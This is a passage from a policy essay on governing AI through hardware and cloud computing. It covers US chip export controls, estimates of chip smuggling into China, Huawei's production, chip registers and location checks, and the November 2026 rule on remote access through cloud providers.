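| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over half for SK Hynix, about a fifth each for the others |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | About half of all chips and two-thirds of computing power for Nvidia |

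Four of the five large designers are American. The fifth, Huawei, accounted for about 6% of the chips in 2025. It relies on a separate Chinese supply chain because American controls restricted its access to TSMC.

### Why computing power seemed easy to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argued that governments could influence AI through its hardware because the hardware has four properties. It is detectable, since training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips in one or more large buildings. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the leading Nvidia chip of 2022, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The hardware is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access to it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply is also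 concentrated in a few companies.

The other ingredients of AI lack these properties. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or a trained model, and nobody can measure a researcher's talent very precisely. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledged that detection has limits, since a government could hide a data centre underground and satellite images do not show which models a data centre is training.

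Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explained why states can exploit such positions. Global networks of finance and information tend to grow unevenly, so most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub, such as Visa's network, can watch what passes through it or cut off an opponent.

The chip industry fits the theory less well, because neither ASML nor TSMC is American. The United States gets its leverage from American chip designers and from the American tools and software that foreign factories use. US export law covers many foreign-made chips that depend on this technology, and several allies have introduced their own controls. Unlike a payment network, a chip factory loses control of its chips once they ship.

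### The American controls since 2022

The first broad controls, in October 2022, banned selling China the chips most useful for AI and the equipment needed to make them. They exempted consumer products such as gaming chips. The rules have changed repeatedly since then, sometimes becoming stricter and sometimes looser.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment for China |
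| October 2023 | Tighter limits that cover more chips |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China |
| July 2025 | H20 restrictions lifted |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips up to the level of the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for five more countries, and for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

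*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the American think tank IFP, estimated that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. The American government approved H200 sales to ten large Chinese companies in May, but the deals stalled because the Chinese authorities had not cleared them, according to Forkast. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November.

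The latest rule, of 16 November 2026, responds to smuggling through other countries. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but American companies that run data centres there do not need one. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that data centres, foreign factories and exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers.

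The same rule formally cancelled a Biden administration regulation that had limited chip sales worldwide. The Commerce Department had announced in early 2025 that it would not enforce that regulation, but did not replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

### How many chips smugglers brought in

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

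According to Grunewald, in most of the alleged cases a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than it has an obvious use for. For example, a firm in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. American prosecutors have charged one of Super Micro's co-founders with smuggling servers to China.

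Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the total. It measures computing power by the number of H100s that would provide it, since a newer chip can do the work of several older ones. It estimates the total in two ways.

One method started with chips that had gone missing or that smugglers had diverted. Court cases and press investigations described about 157,000 of them, equivalent to some 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that investigators and journalists had discovered about a quarter of all smuggling, and reached a central estimate of 530,000.

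The other method started with sellers in China, where reselling the banned chips is legal. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 such sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's annual chip sales, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The central estimate was 700,000.

Combining the two gave a central estimate of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. 660,000 H100s would provide about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

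The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling could be much easier or harder to detect than those crimes. The combined range is also narrower than either method's own range, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are largely unrelated.

One disputed case makes up about 40% of the computing power in the known smuggling cases. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit. Nvidia later said that it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia and Megaspeed are right, the computing power in the known cases falls from 282,000 H100s to about 171,000. Epoch AI's model allows for this possibility.

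Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), another American think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It had found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended CNAS's work to the end of 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100s. Epoch AI also used some of CNAS's figures for sellers.

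Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference fits the other evidence of large-scale smuggling.

### What China makes itself

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates of Huawei's and Nvidia's output. The 2028 figure for Huawei assumes that the company can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

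| | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 4.5 million | 800,000 |
| Chips, 2026 | 5.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Computing power in H100s, 2026 | 23 million | 880,000 |
| Computing power in H100s, 2028 | Nearly 100 million | About 1 million |

Huawei's newest chip has about half the computing power of an H100. Memory limits how many chips Huawei can produce. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips expected in 2026 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and another 750,000 use a slower type. The rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in afterwards. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

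Software is another obstacle. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete the training, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States, and about 10%, including chips made in China, has gone to China. Export controls do not explain all of this difference, because American companies also have more money to spend. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

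The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. The best openly published models are Chinese, and in late 2026 they were some months behind the best American ones. One reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and so needs fewer chips to catch up. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that tighter chip controls and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027.

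A shortage of chips may also reduce the number of users more than the quality of the best model. Companies use most of their AI chips to run models rather than to train them, so a country with few chips can have a good model but offer it to fewer people than a country with more chips could.

### Chips against the five tests

Advanced AI chips depend on fewer suppliers than spammers did in any of the spam cases. The study of spam purchases found 13 banks, while the most advanced chips depend on one maker of chipmaking machines and one manufacturer, TSMC. But a smuggler who is cut off only needs another front company that Nvidia or a server maker will sell to, and there are many possible front companies.

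*Replacement cost* also depends on whether chips are made domestically or smuggled. A country that wants its own supply has to develop machines, factories and memory, while a buyer of smuggled chips pays a markup. In two deals that Epoch AI lists, buyers in China paid 28% and 106% more than the manufacturer's price. These are high markups, but a well-funded AI company can afford them.

The strongest point in favour of chip controls is how long it would take China to replace what they block. Spammers needed days or weeks to open another merchant account, but Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, about eight years after the first broad controls. Smugglers, however, can find new front companies much faster. Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and had bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025.

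The United States has the authority to act, but its agencies have disagreed about how to use it. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had favoured blacklisting Megaspeed, but that the decision lay with the Commerce Department, which did not share their view. The chip controls have been much less consistent than the most successful campaign against spammers' bank accounts, which kept pursuing every new account.

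Nvidia earns money from each sale, much as acquiring banks earned fees from spammers. Those banks began to close accounts quickly once Visa could impose heavy fines. A duty to investigate customers could have a similar effect on chip sellers if the penalty for ignoring warning signs exceeded the profit from the sale.

Chip controls harm lawful users much more than the action against spam did. An honest company in Brazil or Malaysia now has to wait for a licence because some other buyer might send chips to China. Within China, the controls also affect hospitals and universities that want chips for harmless research. The November rule reduces the harm by exempting systems that online retailers and social media companies use.

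Cutting off a buyer also has a less immediate effect with chips than with payments. A bank can close a merchant account at any time and stop all later sales through it. Nvidia can refuse a buyer's next order, but the chips it has already delivered keep working. According to Epoch AI, the last leading model trained on a given type of chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release.

Old chips matter less as the total grows. The computing power the industry adds each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If the world's stock grew at the same pace and smuggling stopped, the share made up of smuggled chips would fall from 3% to about 1.2% in a year. Controls can therefore preserve a lead even though they cannot take chips back. They are much less useful for stopping someone from reaching a fixed amount of computing power.

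### Why a state is harder to stop than a spammer

Spammers sold pills to make money. When card payments stopped, they lost most of their revenue and many gave up. But a state may want AI for its army or intelligence services, and can keep paying even if the project never earns anything. At the H100's original price of $34,000, 100,000 chips cost $3.4 billion. If smugglers doubled the price, the extra $3.4 billion could ruin a company, but a large country could pay it out of its defence budget.

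Two things weaken this objection. Most of the known buyers are companies such as Alibaba, which have to consider costs, so controls can discourage them much as higher costs discouraged spammers. The supply of chips also limits how many a buyer can get, however much it spends. Epoch AI estimated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it could get from Chinese factories, it would spend over $40 billion and still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

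A state can also build substitutes, which spammers rarely could. No affiliate program set up its own card network after losing its bank, for example. China can subsidise chip factories, direct companies to buy from them and accept years of losses. After the American government lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, and in 2026 it held up purchases of the H200. China appears willing to give up some computing power now to depend less on the United States later.

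### Whether the controls work or backfire

Nvidia has been the most prominent critic of the controls and strongly opposed the Biden administration's worldwide rule. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, described the company and Huang as "key drivers" of the argument for selling chips to China as a strategy. According to this argument, Chinese developers will keep using Nvidia's chips if they can buy them, but a ban gives Huawei their money and their help in improving its software. Analysts quoted by Tao in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also thought demand for affordable AI could speed up the move to domestic chips.

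Some evidence supports this view. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper, because official Nvidia exports had paused. Sastry and colleagues also record the objection that the United States acted too early and should have kept China dependent for longer. China responded to the controls by restricting exports of raw materials that chipmakers need.

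IFP argues that the controls do not help Huawei much, because limits on chip-making equipment already prevent it from meeting existing demand, and it could not produce many more chips for extra customers. IFP also expects China to create demand for domestic chips whatever the United States sells. China's treatment of the H20 and H200 supports that prediction.

The think tank CFR, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also argues that the controls work and should remain. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025 and two million in 2026, which it called very aggressive. Even on those assumptions, Huawei's computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. CFR's production figure for 2025 was double the highest public estimates at the time but matches Epoch AI's later estimate, while its figure for 2026 is higher than Epoch AI's 1.5 million. Epoch AI also puts Huawei's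 computing power in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, which supports CFR's conclusion.

Huang has said that China is "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman agree in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware has improved a great deal, but point out that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

If the aim of the controls is to give the United States more computing power than China, the evidence favours the view that they will work for the rest of this decade. The controls on equipment and memory seem to matter most, because they limit what China can build and are hard for smugglers to get around. The longer term is less certain. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

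### When one hidden project is too many

Blocking 90% of spam is useful, and the remaining 10% does limited harm. Some proposed international agreements on AI would need a much higher success rate. If countries agreed not to train models above a certain level of ability, a single secret project could defeat the agreement's purpose.

Smuggled chips were estimated to provide only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but that was comparable to everything xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. Controls would therefore have to be very strict, because keeping 97% of the world's AI computing power out of the wrong hands could still leave enough for a leading laboratory.

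The smuggled chips were spread among many buyers, though. A project that gathered them all in one place would be hard to hide, because 660,000 H100s would draw more than 800 megawatts before cooling, at the rate Sastry and colleagues give for a large cluster. A secret project would have to be much smaller or divide its training among several sites.

More efficient training makes smaller projects more capable. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 3,700 in three years. Its power use would fall from about 130 megawatts to 5, which is no more than many factories use. Efficiency does not necessarily reduce the value of a lead in chips, because the leader can use the same methods with more hardware. But an agreement that limits computing power would have to keep lowering the limit.

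Some proposals therefore set the limit very low. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty that would require countries to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in declared, monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, so inspectors could not find them by looking for large buildings or unusual power use. They would have to track the chips from the factory onwards.

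### Chip registers and location checks

A chip register would list every advanced chip by serial number, with its owner and location. The manufacturer would enter each chip when it left the factory, and owners would report sales and moves. Because so few factories make these chips, inspectors could compare the register with the factories' production records. Inspectors would then visit data centres and ask to see particular chips.

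Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really had been missing, an inspector who asked to see ten chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have had a 99% chance of discovering a loss. If only 1% were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 chips for a 95% chance.

The Megaspeed audit also shows how such checks can fail. Nvidia carried it out in late 2025, about two years after Megaspeed began importing chips. Two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told American officials they did not have Megaspeed's servers, according to Grunewald. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. An international register would need inspectors who do not work for the seller, and a penalty for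 refusing them entry.

Location checks could reveal a missing chip sooner. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. One method measures how long a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the answer within 5 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away, so it can't be in China. A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer.

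A smuggler could try to extract the chip's key and use it to respond from a computer in Malaysia while the chip was in China. He could also disconnect the chip from the internet. If he disconnected it, the check would show that the chip had stopped responding but not where it was, so somebody would have to investigate. Some designs would also make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. Such a chip would be more like a merchant account, because the authorities could cut it off after the sale. Buyers would have good reason to object, since this would let a foreign government or a hacker shut down their data centres.

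A register can work for export controls without China's consent, but only for chips that American companies and their partners sell. An international agreement would also need to cover the million or more chips that Huawei makes each year. China would have to admit inspectors to its factories, and would probably demand similar access to American data centres.

Chips already in use when the register began would remain a problem. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Honest owners could register theirs, but people who bought smuggled chips would have strong reasons not to. Most frontier developers would replace their chips within about four years, but a secret project that needed only a fixed amount of computing power could keep using old ones until they broke down.

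## Cloud computing as a chokepoint

A company that can't buy AI chips may still be able to rent them. A cloud provider keeps the chips in its own data centre and lets customers use them over the internet. It can therefore cut off a customer at once, whereas a chip maker can't take back a chip it has sold. Until November 2026, American export controls let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than a fairly modest amount of computing power.

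### How a cloud provider resembles a bank

A cloud provider, like an acquiring bank, has a contract with its customers, bills them for what they use and can lock them out without a court order.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for cloud providers. As securers, they would protect customers' AI models from theft. As record keepers, they would record who their customers are and how much computing power each uses. As verifiers, they would check what customers report about their work, and as enforcers, they would refuse or end service to customers who break the rules. Acquiring banks already did something like the last three for card payments.

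A customer who loses a cloud account loses less than a spammer who lost a merchant account, because no bank is withholding months of the customer's revenue. A developer can also save the progress of a training run and continue it elsewhere. The saved files for a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might take up 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about three hours. Finding another 100,000 connected chips would take much longer, since few providers have that many idle.

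The cloud market has a few very large companies and many small ones. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 30% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Those figures include ordinary storage and websites, so they don't measure each company's share of rented AI chips. "Neoclouds", smaller firms that mainly rent out AI chips, took in about $5 billion that quarter, roughly 5% of the market, and were growing much faster than the large companies.

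Three companies hold 63% of the cloud market, but they are a weaker chokepoint than that share suggests because a customer whom all three refuse can go to a neocloud. Anyone who can borrow enough money and find a building with enough electricity can start one. Megaspeed, for example, became a major buyer of Nvidia chips within about two years.

### Renting chips that a company could not buy

Renting was legal because American export law covered things that crossed a border. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. BIS confirmed this view in 2014.

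According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), sellers had needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. But the subsidiary could still rent the same chips from a local firm.

Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Megaspeed supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, so that the company could train a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips.

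The case of Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, attracted the most attention in Washington. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high as the latest American models. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, points out that remote use was legal at the time. A few days after the accusation, BIS investigators began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips.

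### From customer checks to export licences

The first American attempt to regulate cloud customers focused on know-your-customer checks like those that banks carry out. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers, and foreign companies that resold their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the reports on AI training.

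Members of Congress then tried to extend export controls to rented chips. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but had not become law by early December 2026. A second bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This system would depend on providers' willingness to report paying customers.

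The government issued a new rule without waiting for Congress. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. BIS had earlier shelved a draft rule to curb sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers later can also need a licence for the chips it already has.

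"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total is about 15,800, and the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed in the example below, that many H100s would take more than ten years to train a leading model.

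The rule also adds together "linked data centres", which share work over a network. Otherwise, a company could have rented 750 chips in each of many buildings and used them as one system.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that continue without one "may face future export restrictions". The United States can therefore stop a data centre from receiving more chips, which gives it some of the power over foreign data centres that Visa had over foreign banks. The threat is stronger against a company that wants to expand than against one that plans only to earn money from the chips it already has.

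The rule's licence applies to the chips and related technology, though some accounts, such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe the rule as treating remote access itself as an export. The difference matters because BIS's powers developed around physical goods, and Stanciuc reported doubts in August about whether they covered cloud services at all.

Controlling chip exports also leaves a gap, because a chip that stays in the United States is never exported. Nanos, Patel and Sherman write in *No Red Flags* (2026) that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

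The January 2026 rule that allowed some chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to use know-your-customer procedures to keep forbidden parties from using the chips remotely. American customer checks are therefore tied to particular chips and countries, while the 2024 proposal would have covered every foreign customer of an American cloud provider.

### What one large training run looks like to the provider

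President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a customer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations on H100s that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of their rated speed. The run needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14), or 250 billion, chip-seconds, which is about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

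The table compares the provider's records for this run with those for the same work split equally among ten customers, each using a different provider. The price of $2 per chip-hour is an assumption. The power figures use the rate given earlier for a large cluster of H100s.

| | One customer | Each of ten customers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Time | 29 days | 29 days |
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 6.9 million |
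| Bill | $139 million | $13.9 million |
| Power before cooling | 125 megawatts | 12.5 megawatts |
| Operations actually performed | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Operations possible at full rated speed | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

No provider could overlook the single customer, because its sales staff would have negotiated the order months in advance and its engineers would have had to connect all the chips with fast links. At full rated speed, 28 million chip-hours are enough for 10^26 operations, so the provider could ask about any order above 28 million chip-hours without knowing how efficiently the customer used the chips.

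A customer could also use 10,000 chips for 289 days. The monthly bill would be much lower, but the total would be the same, so the provider would have to add up each customer's use over time.

The ten customers are harder to notice. Each looks like a medium-sized AI company, and even running at full speed for the whole rental, its chips could not have reached a quarter of the reporting level.

 If the rule only asks providers to report customers above 10^26 operations, none of the ten providers has anything to report.

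Splitting the work is technically difficult because chips that train one model together normally exchange results every few seconds. For a model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each, every exchange involves 2 terabytes. Ten groups of chips in different cities that did this every ten seconds would each need a connection of 1.6 terabits per second, far more than cloud customers normally rent.

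Researchers have developed methods that let each group work alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. If the groups exchanged results every 500 steps, or about every 83 minutes, each would need an average of only 3.2 gigabits per second. The run might need more computing to reach the same quality. Each provider could see 2 terabytes going to the same few addresses at regular intervals, but a large company's backups can look similar.

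Someone who compared all ten providers' records would have a much better chance, because the orders would start and end at about the same time and the transfers would match. Visa could see payments from every bank in its network, but no company has a similar view of all the cloud providers. American banks deal with a similar problem by reporting cash transactions above $10,000 to a government agency, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. A register of large chip rentals could work the same way, and would fit the record-keeping role that Heim and colleagues propose.

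A low limit based on the customer's nationality makes splitting much less useful. Each of the ten customers rents about 13 times as many chips as the November rule allows without a licence. To stay below the limit, the project would need at least 132 data centres, and if it connected them for a single run, they would probably count as linked. It would be far easier to hide the ten customers' ties to China.

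### What providers can learn without reading customers' data

Heim and colleagues argue that providers can estimate the type of work and the amount of computing from non-confidential information, most of which they already have. The table lists the main clues and their limits.

| Question | What the provider can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Contract, payments, company records | Front companies |
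| How much computing did it use? | Chips, hours, electricity | Work split among providers |
| Is it training a model or running one? | Traffic between chips, changes in load over the day | Some work looks like both |
| What is the model for? | The customer's own description | Hard to check without seeing code or data |

Counting chip-hours is the most reliable of these checks, because the provider has to count them to bill the customer, and the customer can't hide chips that the provider owns.

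Telling training from everyday use takes more judgement. In a typical training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and constantly exchange data. When a company runs a finished model for the public, smaller groups of chips answer separate requests, and the load rises and falls with the time of day. But developers increasingly train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, which requires running the model a great deal. A customer could also disguise the pattern by adding pointless work, though it would have to pay for the extra chip-hours.

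How much the provider sees also depends on the service. If it supplies the software that manages the job, it may know a good deal about the job. Some customers rent whole machines and install everything themselves, so the provider sees little more than electricity use and network traffic.

The November rule raises the hardest question in the table, which is what the work is for. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each visitor. A Chinese social media company can therefore rent 10,000 chips for recommendations without the licence it would need to train a chatbot on the same chips. The data centre that rents out the chips has to either believe the company's description of the work or examine the work itself.

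Spam pharmacies that mislabeled their sales exploited a similar distinction, but outsiders could expose them with a test purchase because the pharmacies had to sell to the public. A secret training run has no public customers, so outsiders can't use a test purchase to identify the data centre running it.

A provider can enforce a limit on chip-hours using only its billing records. But a rule that depends on what the customer is doing brings back part of the problem of content filtering, because the provider has to classify each job from indirect clues, and the customer can change the job to mislead it. The number of cases is much more manageable than with spam, however. Few customers in the world rent 10,000 chips, so a provider can assign people to investigate each one, visit its offices and ask its engineers what they are building.

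### The objection from privacy

Customers would have good reason to leave a cloud provider that inspected their work. AI companies keep their most valuable secrets on rented machines, and hospitals and banks process personal records there. Even a record of how much computing power a company uses can reveal its plans to a competitor, and some cloud providers are competitors because they also develop AI models.

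A high enough threshold removes much of this objection. At $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $1.1 million a month, so a threshold at that level exempts students, most researchers and nearly all small businesses. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks for every foreign customer, even one renting only enough to run a small website.

Checking the identity of large customers also reveals less about them than inspecting their work. A provider that rents out $14 million worth of computing time normally wants to know who will pay the bill. The new duty mainly adds a requirement to trace the customer's owners, which banks in many countries already have to do for company accounts. The exemption for recommender systems is harder to reconcile with privacy, because a provider that doesn't inspect the customer's work may have only the customer's word that the exemption applies.

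### Whether providers will turn customers away

A provider that has borrowed money to buy chips loses income every hour they stand idle, so, like the acquiring banks, it has a reason not to question its customers too closely. Before the rule, Nvidia had said it would not sell to customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, which still allowed them to rent out up to half.

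Suppliers changed their behaviour quickly once they risked breaking the law. Within about a week, companies that sold Nvidia chips had told neoclouds that they would supply none if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to CNBC's sources (cited in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Dell and Super Micro had told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship servers already on order. They also relay reports that banks had paused loans for related projects.

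Some banks had likewise stopped serving online pharmacies altogether, but only after Visa began imposing large fines. Chip sellers did not wait for a penalty, perhaps because Megaspeed was already under investigation and Congress was watching.

In both cases companies went further than the rules required. The November rule lets a data centre provide Chinese customers with the equivalent of 760 H100s without a licence, but sellers reportedly require data centres to provide none. A seller can't easily monitor who rents a data centre's chips or how many they rent, so a complete ban is simpler to enforce. The ban also excludes a Chinese university or start-up that wants 50 chips.

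There are some early signs of an effect. Stan reports that thousands of B300s, among Nvidia's newest chips, went up for sale, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and that the price of renting one fell by about 7% in a month. AIAIAI.FYI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business.

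These figures measure lost business for data centres, and some of the capacity may go to other customers. They do not yet show how much computing power Chinese developers have lost, because existing services can continue until February. Rental prices also change for many other reasons.

Data centre operators have a fairer complaint about how the new rule treats past contracts. For years they could rely on the government's published view that renting out computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese companies were legal. An operator that fears punishment for old contracts may hide its records instead of helping investigators.

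### Where customers could go instead

The largest AI developers can avoid cloud providers by building their own data centres. Rules for providers do not cover developers that do this, so a government that wanted to know about every large training run would also have to require reports from developers. A Chinese company that builds its own data centre still needs chips, so it still faces the export controls on them.

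Customers could also move to providers in countries that do not enforce the rule. The United States has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties, including import restrictions and further licence rules (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A country may accept those risks if it values Chinese investment more than American chips, but its data centres would then have trouble buying new chips.

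These threats don't affect Chinese cloud companies that use Huawei's chips. Those companies can't yet replace a large foreign cluster, because Huawei makes too few chips. As Huawei's output grows, a refusal to rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese developer will do less damage, just as a bank's refusal matters less to a seller whose customers will pay in Bitcoin.
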